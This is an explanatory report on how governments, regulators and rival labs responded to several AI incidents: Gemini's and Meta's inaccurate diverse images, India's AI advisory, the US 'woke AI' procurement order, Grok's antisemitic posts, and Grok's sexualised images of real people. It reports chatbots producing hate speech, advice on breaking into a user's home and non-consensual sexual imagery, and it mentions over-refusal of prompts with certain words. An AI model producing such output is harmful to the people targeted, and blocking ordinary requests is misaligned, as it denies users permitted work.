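Imagine also refused prompts with certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave", so it shared Gemini's excess caution as well. Meta did not immediately comment.

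By Monday 4 March, the output of Meta's Imagine had apparently changed. When PetaPixel tried the same prompts again for *Meta's AI Image Generator Accused of Making 'Woke' Pictures Like Google* (2024), the results were less inaccurate, and the site concluded that Meta "may have fixed" the problem over the weekend. Image generators give different pictures each time, so a few better pictures are weak evidence of a fix. Stronger evidence is that Imagine drew a group of popes on Friday but ignored every request for a pope on Monday, which looks more like a new block than chance. Meta did not confirm a fix or a block.

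If Meta did change Imagine, this is one of the few visible cases of a developer altering its product after a rival's incident. But it isn't spillover, because Imagine had the same fault and critics were attacking Meta for its own pictures. The right-wing commentator Aaron Ginn wrote that Meta's AI was woke "just like Google's". The Gemini affair gave reporters a reason to test Imagine. Without it, the fault might have gone unnoticed for longer, since users could reach Imagine only through a special website or a menu inside Facebook and Instagram messages.

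The cause was probably a shared practice of rewriting users' requests. A Platformer writer recalled that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 had also edited his requests to add gender and racial diversity when OpenAI released it as part of ChatGPT. So at least two companies rewrote requests in this way, and a third produced the same errors but did not explain its method. The Platformer article appeared on the day of Google's pause, too early to show whether OpenAI then changed anything.

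### What competitors made of it

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google and OpenAI, was among the loudest critics, calling Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that Musk also applied the words "woke" and "racist" to OpenAI. That extended the blame to a company whose product had not caused the outcry, but Musk had a commercial reason to do so, and his words restricted no one.

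Musk's company, xAI, had a chatbot, Grok, to offer people who shared this view. By July 2025, xAI was positioning Grok as anti-woke, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. The article doesn't link that choice to Gemini, and Musk's hostility to what he calls woke technology extends beyond that incident.

Around the same time, Gab, a right-wing social network, launched 91 chatbots with instructions to deny the Holocaust and to call climate change a scam. Platformer mentioned them in its article on Gemini, but they were not a response to Gemini's pictures. Gab had released them over the previous month, mostly before users noticed the pictures.

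### India's advisory on untested models

On 1 March 2024, the day of the Axios test, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told technology companies to get its permission before deploying unreliable AI models. Gemini had prompted this too, but with a text answer rather than images. A week before the advisory, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, had complained about Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. He called the answer a direct violation of the country's rules for online intermediaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*.

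Companies had to do the following with immediate effect:

- get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India
- label such models and warn users, through a pop-up that asks for consent, that the output might be wrong
- make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections
- mark AI-generated text and media with metadata or identifiers, so that others could trace it
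- report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done

The ministry addressed the advisory to all intermediaries and platforms, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*, which describes it as non-binding. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission, as Scroll.in's *Only ‘large platforms’ need Centre’s permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024) reported. Companies still had to guess what the ministry meant by "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet" because it had not defined the terms uniformly, as IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* notes.

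The permission requirement lasted 14 days. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that required neither permission nor a status report. Companies could now release an unreliable model if they labelled it and warned users about its output. The law firm AZB & Partners presumed, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), that industry concerns had led to the change.

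The advisory clearly shows official action reaching developers who had done nothing. Meta and OpenAI were to ask permission because Google's chatbot had insulted, or seemed to insult, the prime minister. But the ministry also had other motives. JSA, another Indian law firm, connects the advisory in *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) both to the row over Gemini and to an earlier advisory on deepfakes, dated 23 December 2023. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024) describes a government tightening its scrutiny of foreign technology companies before national elections. Gemini's answer probably determined when the ministry acted and what it required for AI models, but the concern with elections and false content was older.

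The image controversy may have played a small part in the advisory. *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*, a copy of an Indian press report, quotes the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying at an event that week that "racial biases and many other biases will not be tolerated" in Gemini. He spoke days after Google's pause, when Gemini's treatment of race was in the news worldwide. But the complaint that led to the advisory concerned the answer about Modi.

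### From an outcry to an executive order

American politicians took up the images at once. The New York Post ran a cover story on them, and House Republicans reposted it with the caption "Joe Biden's America", blaming a Democratic president for a private company's product. This made the images a partisan issue before any official proposed a rule. Platformer expected the subject to come up at a congressional hearing and chatbots' restrictive content policies to provoke a backlash from Republicans in Congress.

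On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening section gives three examples of ideological bias in AI. In the first, "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

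Trump's order names no company, but its first example closely matches the complaints about Gemini. Meta's Imagine had also drawn Black popes and diverse Founding Fathers, and TechRepublic took the order to refer to both products. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), repeats the image example almost word for word. These documents are evidence of a link to the Gemini incident, but the link depends on recognising the incident from its description.

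The order also differs from Raghavan on the cause of the pictures. It attributes them to the developer training the model to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, whereas he had described a correction for stereotypes that lacked an exception for history. In both accounts, Google deliberately adjusted the model to show more varied people. They differ on whether the wrong pictures were an accepted consequence of that choice or an oversight. The evidence favours an oversight, since Google withdrew the feature within two days of the complaints.

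Federal agencies may buy only those large language models (LLMs) that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking.* A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality.* A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not bend its answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

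The government acts here as a customer, and the order states that it should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace. A company that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore both principles, so they apply to a whole class of systems, but only within the large federal market.

The order also fits its leading example badly, because it defines an LLM as a model that generates natural-language responses, which leaves out a pure image generator like Imagen 2. It does cover the chatbot that passes requests to the image generator, and if Platformer was right that Gemini rewrote the requests, part of the fault lay with the chatbot. But an agency that bought only an image tool would face a weaker requirement.

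### What every supplier must provide

The White House's budget office had 120 days to turn the principles into instructions, which meant until 20 November 2025. It issued them three weeks late, on 11 December, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). An agency that asks for bids on an LLM must now request four things from every vendor:

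1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
2. a model, system or data card, a document that summarises training, known risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for example when the public will talk to the model directly. It may then request the system prompt, results of tests for political bias, a list of what the safety filters block, and details of any training done outside the United States. It may also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

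The contract must make the relevant requirements "material", meaning that eligibility and payment depend on them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency then has grounds to end the contract for default. Under Trump's order, the vendor should also pay the costs of taking the model out of service.

These duties don't apply to national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply them there. Models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence are also exempt, though agencies should still check them. For image, voice and similar tools, agencies need to use the guidance only "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

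The basic requirements add little work for a large developer, because most of them concern documents that such companies already write for other customers. A developer can also satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about its system prompt, specifications or tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts only weak scrutiny.

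The duties still apply to companies regardless of their conduct. To sell to federal agencies, a developer whose chatbot never produced images like Gemini's Black Founding Fathers must supply the same documents as Google. So must xAI, which had promoted Grok as the opposite of woke. This counts as spillover even by the strict test, but the burden is light.

### Where the rule stood in late 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, but some took much longer. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles in May. Two larger buyers followed in the autumn with noticeably different terms.

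The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, consulted companies on two drafts of an AI contract clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, compared the texts and found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" were mostly gone. The final clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

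GSA still kept some of the substance of its earlier drafts. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful. But if the government ends a contract because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor pays at most 25% of the affected order's value towards the costs of removing the model. The clause covers only purchases in which the language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Some people who had commented on the drafts welcomed the result but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

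The Pentagon kept the original language. In a memorandum of 20 October, its head of acquisition policy, John Tenaglia, reminded purchasing staff that they must comply with the president's order and the budget office's guidance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three attachments with template wording for each stage of a purchase. Offices can adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of each purchase. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to an official's written notice of an output that seems to violate the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

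By the end of October 2026, a company selling the same model to both buyers could face an explicit neutrality rule in one contract and a duty of reasonable effort in GSA's. The budget office asks agencies for terms "addressing compliance" with the principles, which is loose enough that GSA may consider its milder clause sufficient.

### The incident or the change of administration?

The delay between the incident and the general rule depends on what counts as the rule. The table counts from Google's pause.

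| Date | Event | Days since the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | Google pauses images of people | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | 333 |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs the order | 517 |
| 11 December 2025 | The budget office issues its guidance | 658 |
| 11 March 2026 | Deadline for agencies' new policies | 748 |
| 19 October 2026 | GSA's clause takes effect | 970 |
| 20 October 2026 | The Pentagon issues its templates | 971 |

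Joe Biden was president for almost two-thirds of the 17 months before the order. Slow legislation doesn't explain that time, because a president can sign a procurement order without Congress. The Biden administration had little reason to want one, since its opponents were using Gemini's images against it. The next administration signed the order 184 days after taking office.

The White House would probably have issued an order like the July one without Gemini. Trump had already signed an order in January 2025 calling for AI development free from ideological bias, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. The fact sheet presents the July order as part of a campaign against DEI that had covered federal contracts, the aviation regulator, the armed forces, the Foreign Service and school discipline. The campaign continued in fields where no AI system had misbehaved. In March 2026 Trump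 ordered agencies to bar "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by federal contractors, and Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026) describes a court challenge to that order by five associations.

The order needed examples of biased AI, and Gemini's images were famous and easy to understand. They may have helped to persuade officials that developers would build political judgements into their products unless buyers objected. But the order's other two examples would have served the same purpose, though less vividly. The rule would have been very unlikely without the change of administration, but it could well have been made without Gemini's images.

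The incident may have influenced the wording of the rule. The truth-seeking principle lists "historical accuracy" first among the things a model must prioritise, an odd choice for a general chatbot standard but an understandable one if its drafters had Gemini's images of Black Founding Fathers in mind. GSA's version drops the word "historical" and requires the contractor's model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

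## Who acted after Grok's extremist posts in 2025, and against whom?

xAI had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots such as Gemini. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories on X, the social network that xAI owns. A Turkish court, the Polish government, the European Commission and dozens of members of the US Congress responded, but they directed nearly everything they did at Grok, X or xAI. Researchers at two rival labs criticised xAI in public. No lab appears to have announced a review of its own chatbot, and the Pentagon announced a contract for xAI six days after the posts.

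### What Grok posted and how xAI explained it

Grok replies publicly on X when users mention its account. In mid-May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about other things. It also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. No government appears to have acted over the May posts at the time.

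On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Dawn reported that in the following days Grok remarked on how many Hollywood executives are Jewish. On 8 July it recommended Hitler as the person to deal with an X user who had a Jewish-sounding surname, and it called itself "MechaHitler". *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, reports that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), from Congressman Gottheimer's office, documents that Grok also described sexual violence against a particular user and gave advice on breaking into his home. In other languages it insulted Turkish and Polish politicians. xAI started deleting posts on the evening of 8 July and temporarily disabled the account.

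xAI's explanation shifted over the following days, much as Microsoft's had after Tay. On 9 July Musk blamed a user who had wanted a controversial statement, and said that Grok had been too eager to please. At the weekend the company apologised and blamed a software update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the details: the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, added a set of old instructions to the bot by mistake, and stayed in place for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had lasted.

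In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple". Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, reported that the bot's old instructions were to speak frankly without fear of offending the politically correct, and to match the user's tone. xAI deleted them, added tests before each release and published the bot's new system prompt.

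Lim's account is incomplete, because an update that went live late on 7 July can't explain what Grok posted over the preceding weekend. "Bug" is also not quite the right word for instructions that somebody at xAI had once written on purpose. The dispute is over whether xAI meant to use them in July.

For other developers, the cause of the posts matters more than the intention. Lim wrote that xAI had not altered the model's parameters or training data, and that the fault lay only in the software connecting Grok to X. If so, other chatbots were at no special risk. But she was replying to House members who had asked why people should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data, which emerged once xAI removed certain filters. Her answer doesn't settle that question, because a new instruction can bring out a tendency the model already had. Other developers also train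 on huge amounts of internet text, so their models could have the same tendency.

xAI's next model, Grok 4, launched on the night of 9 July and had related trouble within days. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes two faults that the company then admitted. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts again. As with Sydney, publicity about a chatbot's misconduct had affected a later model, this time through web search rather than training data.

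### The official responses

| Date (2025) | Who acted | Legal basis | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Ankara court | Internet law, on public-order grounds | About 50 Grok posts | X removed some and hid the rest in Turkey |
| 9 July (announced) | Ankara prosecutor | Laws against insulting state figures and religion | Grok | No known charges |
| 9 July | Polish government | Digital Services Act (DSA) | X | The Commission questioned X in September |
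| 9 July | A German member of parliament | None | xAI | No known sanctions |
| 10 July | 20 members of the US House | None | xAI | Written reply in August |
| 15 July | European Commission | DSA | X and xAI | A technical meeting |
| 21 July | 16 members of Congress | None | xAI | No known public reply |
| September | Turkish court | Internet law, Article 8/A | Grok's X account | X had not complied by 12 September |
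| 19 September | European Commission | DSA | X | No decision on the posts by the end of the year |

Turkey acted first. The Ankara prosecutor's office began proceedings on its own initiative over what Grok had written about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, according to the news site Bianet. The offences under investigation carry sentences of up to four years, the Stockholm Center for Freedom reported. It is unclear whom the prosecutors could charge, since a chatbot can't be prosecuted.

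Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said the country had not imposed a total ban on Grok but would do so if necessary, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Early headlines, including that of WTOP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025), had announced a ban on the chatbot itself. The confusion may come from a second order. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* mentions a July ban on Grok, separate from the ruling on the 50 posts, that nobody carried out.

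In September a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns* reported that the account was still accessible in Turkey on 12 September. Even if X had complied, Turkish users could still have used the chatbot inside X.

The orders continued a long-standing practice of blocking online content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* cites a 2023 count of more than 219,000 blocked web addresses in the country, and mentions a court order that blocked the X account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, a jailed opposition politician. Turkish courts also blocked Grok posts that weren't insults. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports a press freedom monitor's count of posts blocked since February 2025, which included claims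 about favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation and fake diplomas. The count is far below the 50 posts in the July order, so the monitor must have counted differently. Turkish courts treated Grok much as they treat human users of X, by blocking individual posts or accounts. Most other chatbots answer in private, so courts have no public posts to block.

### Poland's complaint and the Commission's answer

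Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission on 9 July, asking it to investigate an alleged breach of the DSA and prevent further abuses of EU citizens' rights. Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes him as suspecting that the harm happened "by design", because xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect statements. Reuters reported that he also told a radio station he wanted the Commission to consider fining X.

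Gawkowski, like the Turkish prosecutor, was partly defending his own country's leaders. Grok had abused several Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Heise's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* notes that Gawkowski's letter focused on swearing and defamation, and calls this a very restrained description of posts that had caused a worldwide outcry mainly for their antisemitism.

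The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Grok is "integrated into X" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*). The Commission had already designated X as a very large online platform, so X had to assess the risks that Grok posed, as it would for any other feature. This let the Commission act without a new rule for chatbots, but it also confined the case to X. The same reasoning would cover Meta's AI assistant inside Facebook and Instagram, which are also designated platforms, yet the Commission does not appear to have questioned Meta because of Grok's posts.

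The Commission called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting on 15 July (Kolodny, *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*). On 19 September, 72 days after Gawkowski's letter, it sent X a formal request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement reproduced by IT-Online. In November, Regnier called further output from Grok "appalling" and said the Commission was again in touch with X (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*).

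The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December for deceptive design, opaque advertising and poor data access for researchers, none of which concerned Grok. It opened a formal investigation into Grok only on 26 January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives those images as its example of illegal content. Gawkowski's complaint therefore led to questions but not, on its own, to the investigation he had requested.

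Other European politicians had even less effect. Ralf Stegner, a German member of parliament, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the posts "must not be tolerated" and called for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Europe's Clash With Musk's xAI Escalates on Grok's Rants* (2025). The liberal Renew Europe group in the European Parliament demanded an immediate EU response (Stuer 2025, in *Lessons from Grok*). One of its members, Sandro Gozi, urged the Commission to open a formal inquiry. He also said the case raised concerns about how the EU governs generative AI, one of the few official remarks that went beyond Musk's companies.

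### Letters from Congress

American legislators wrote to Musk twice in two weeks. Democrats Tom Suozzi and Josh Gottheimer and Republican Don Bacon led the first letter, dated 10 July, which 17 other House Democrats signed. They asked what xAI had changed, whether it had trained Grok on Nazi material and how it kept such posts away from children. Lim replied with the "bug" letter.

Fourteen senators and two members of the House, again from both parties, sent the second letter on 21 July. They asked about the tests xAI ran before each update and whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism. They also asked what had become of the checks that xAI promised in May, less than eight weeks before the July update, and whether xAI planned a "conspiracy" version of Grok in which antisemitic remarks would be "a feature rather than a bug". They wanted answers by 11 August.

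Neither group had issued a subpoena or threatened a penalty, so xAI could have ignored them, and no bill appears to have followed. The 2025 letters came from a much larger group of legislators but went only to xAI, whereas in 2023 Senator Bennet had sent the same questions to five companies, including two whose chatbots had done nothing wrong. Suozzi came closest to drawing a general lesson. He thanked xAI for its thorough reply and added that AI companies racing to build the most successful product must be vigilant against bigoted output, but he did not announce any questions for the other companies.

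### What rival labs did

Researchers at rival labs also directed their criticism at xAI. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had published no system card, the usual safety report, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" worsened users' emotional dependence. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 without a safety report "reckless".

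Both researchers were mainly complaining about Grok 4's missing safety report, although Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* presented their remarks as a reaction to the "MechaHitler" scandal. The two events fell in the same week, and the scandal probably drew more attention to the complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

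Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had both recently released models before publishing the accompanying reports, but said that they at least tested their models and wrote up the findings. This presented xAI as the exception in an otherwise acceptable industry, setting other developers apart from it instead of spreading the blame to them. This view also suited people working for xAI's competitors, although the missing report was a matter of public record and xAI had promised this kind of transparency at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

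Neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai reports that a rival checked its own chatbot for the same fault. A lab could have checked quietly, but the others had an easy reason not to, because xAI blamed its old instructions, which they did not use. The clearest trace of the episode at another lab is the mention of "MechaHitler" in Anthropic's research on persona vectors.

xAI did eventually publish a risk management framework and its first model card. The critic ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that the company's test for misalignment was far too weak: xAI would release a model as long as it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie. The rivals' criticism may have hurried xAI along, but the company already owed such a document under its Seoul commitment.

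A year later there was no sign that Grok's posts had made the industry stricter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the July 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Its highest grade was Anthropic's C+, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade.

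### xAI's contracts with the US government

The Pentagon, the largest customer, did not punish xAI, though customers could have acted more quickly than regulators. On 14 July it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google and Anthropic, on the same terms as one OpenAI had received on 17 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Fortune (2025) predicted that the deal would raise eyebrows, coming so soon after the posts.

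The Pentagon must have chosen its suppliers before 8 July, so the award shows only that the posts did not stop it. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) reports that ten Jewish Democrats in the House wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether Musk could alter the government's version of Grok on his own, and whether anyone had audited it. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that xAI was a late addition, which the Pentagon had not considered before March, and asked how its contract differed from the others (Senator Warren's office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025)). The contract stayed in place. At the start of September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon would add Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which had 1.7 million users and until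 then had offered only Google's Gemini.

The posts may have delayed a deal between xAI and GSA, the government's purchasing agency. GSA staff met xAI's representatives on 4 June, and the two sides seemed close to a deal like those that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced. In August, xAI was missing from both the new deals and GSA's new AI platform. Wired reported that the plan had collapsed after Grok's antisemitic posts, and two of its sources said they believed the posts were the reason.

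That evidence is testimony from unnamed employees about other people's motives. Futurism, summarising Wired's account, noted that GSA's leaders were still asking about progress on Grok a week after the posts, and that the official reason for dropping it was unclear. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence was not a final decision (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*), and its head of AI said a safety team was still evaluating Grok. Musk had also recently fallen out with Trump, which could have delayed a deal with any of Musk's companies.

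The delay was short, whatever its cause. On 25 September, 79 days after the posts, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. FedScoop reported that this was the longest term GSA had yet agreed for such an offer. GSA called Grok the "final frontier model" to join its range, so OpenAI, Anthropic and the others had already signed. If the posts did hold xAI back, its rivals gained a few weeks' head start.

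### Testing six chatbots for antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, was among the first to complain about Grok, but it also looked beyond xAI. On 8 July 2025 it called on all companies that build language models to employ experts on extremist rhetoric. ADL researchers tested six models between August and October 2025, and *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* reported the results on 28 January 2026.

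The researchers held more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, grouped into anti-Jewish tropes, hostility to Zionism and extremism. They imitated ordinary users rather than people trying to trick the model, and used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. Human and AI evaluators then scored whether each model recognised a false or hateful claim and argued against it.

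Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 80 points out of 100. Grok scored lowest, with 21, Gizmodo reported, although it did well on the survey questions. The other four models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. All six had gaps. On average, they did best on survey questions and worst on summaries, where some supplied arguments for a hateful document without any warning.

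The ADL tested whether models would challenge hatred that users presented to them, whereas Grok had introduced hatred itself, so these scores don't measure the risk of another "MechaHitler". The results also depend on the ADL's definitions, and people disagree about when criticism of Zionism is antisemitic. Still, a gap of 59 points between two models suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, which weakens the case for blaming a cause common to all chatbots.

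It is also doubtful that Grok's posts prompted the project. Testing began the month after them, but the ADL did not give them as a reason in its announcement, and it had already reported "concerning" bias in other leading models, including Meta's and Google's, in a study earlier in 2025. Even if the posts did contribute, the ADL is a private organisation and nobody was required to act on its index.

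### Many countries, one company

Officials or legislators in Turkey, Poland, Germany, the United States and the EU's institutions all reacted to the posts within two weeks. No earlier chatbot scandal had drawn such a geographically wide official response. But the response barely extended beyond xAI and X. No rival is known to have changed a product, no authority is known to have questioned another developer because of the posts, and nobody made a new rule.

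The scandal had limited effect even within Musk's companies. While it was going on, Musk announced that Grok would soon be available in Tesla cars. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on 9 July but gave no reason, and Dawn reported no known connection with the posts.

Trump signed his order on "woke AI" only 15 days after Grok's posts, but they are not among the reasons it gives.

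## Why did the reaction to Grok's sexualised images end in a rule for all providers?

In late December 2025, less than six months after Grok's antisemitic posts on X, users of the platform began using the chatbot to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Several of the authorities that had responded to the posts responded again, but this time the EU also changed its law. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems made to produce such images and required every provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, to have safeguards against them. The EU was already amending the Act when the scandal broke, and specialised apps had been undressing people in photographs before then.

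### What Grok's image editor did

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X. Some used it to undress people in pictures without their consent, according to an AFP report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Most of these people appeared to be women, and about 2% looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to judge their ages, so the 2% is a rough estimate.

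Eunews (2026) reported that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexually explicit images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

In mid-January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also promised to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Users could get around a country-based block with a VPN, which hides their location, as Storey pointed out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects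 had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

### The investigations of X and xAI

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says it was one of the first in the world to act. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep users from seeing the worst kinds and remove illegal posts quickly once they know of them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers withdraw or internet providers block the site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

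Nine months later, Ofcom still had not decided whether X had broken the law on illegal content. Ofcom (2026) said in its October update that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now judge whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think that X failed, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before it can make a final decision and impose any penalty.

Ofcom's one firm finding, on a separate issue, was that users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X in some circumstances. Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case after X changed its service, but it still monitors the age checks.

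The law did not let Ofcom investigate whether Grok's separate app and website had created illegal images. Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on whether it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Many chatbots therefore fall partly or wholly outside the Act. Even so, xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, changed the separate service after talks with Ofcom. In January it blocked images of real people in revealing clothes. Later it stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images on the service and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots.

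The European Commission opened its investigation of X under the DSA on 26 January. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) reproduces the Commission's statement that the risks "seem to have materialised". The case rests on the duties to assess and reduce risks in Articles 34 and 35. X also has to give the Commission a special risk report on Grok's functions, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026). The Commission can impose measures while the case is open, or accept binding promises from X. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, still treated the outcome as open.

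| Authority | Opened | What it is examining | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | X's duties on illegal content and complaints | No published decision |
| California | January 2026 | X | No known result |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Early 2026 | Grok and X | No known result |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | X's assessment and reduction of risks from Grok | No decision |

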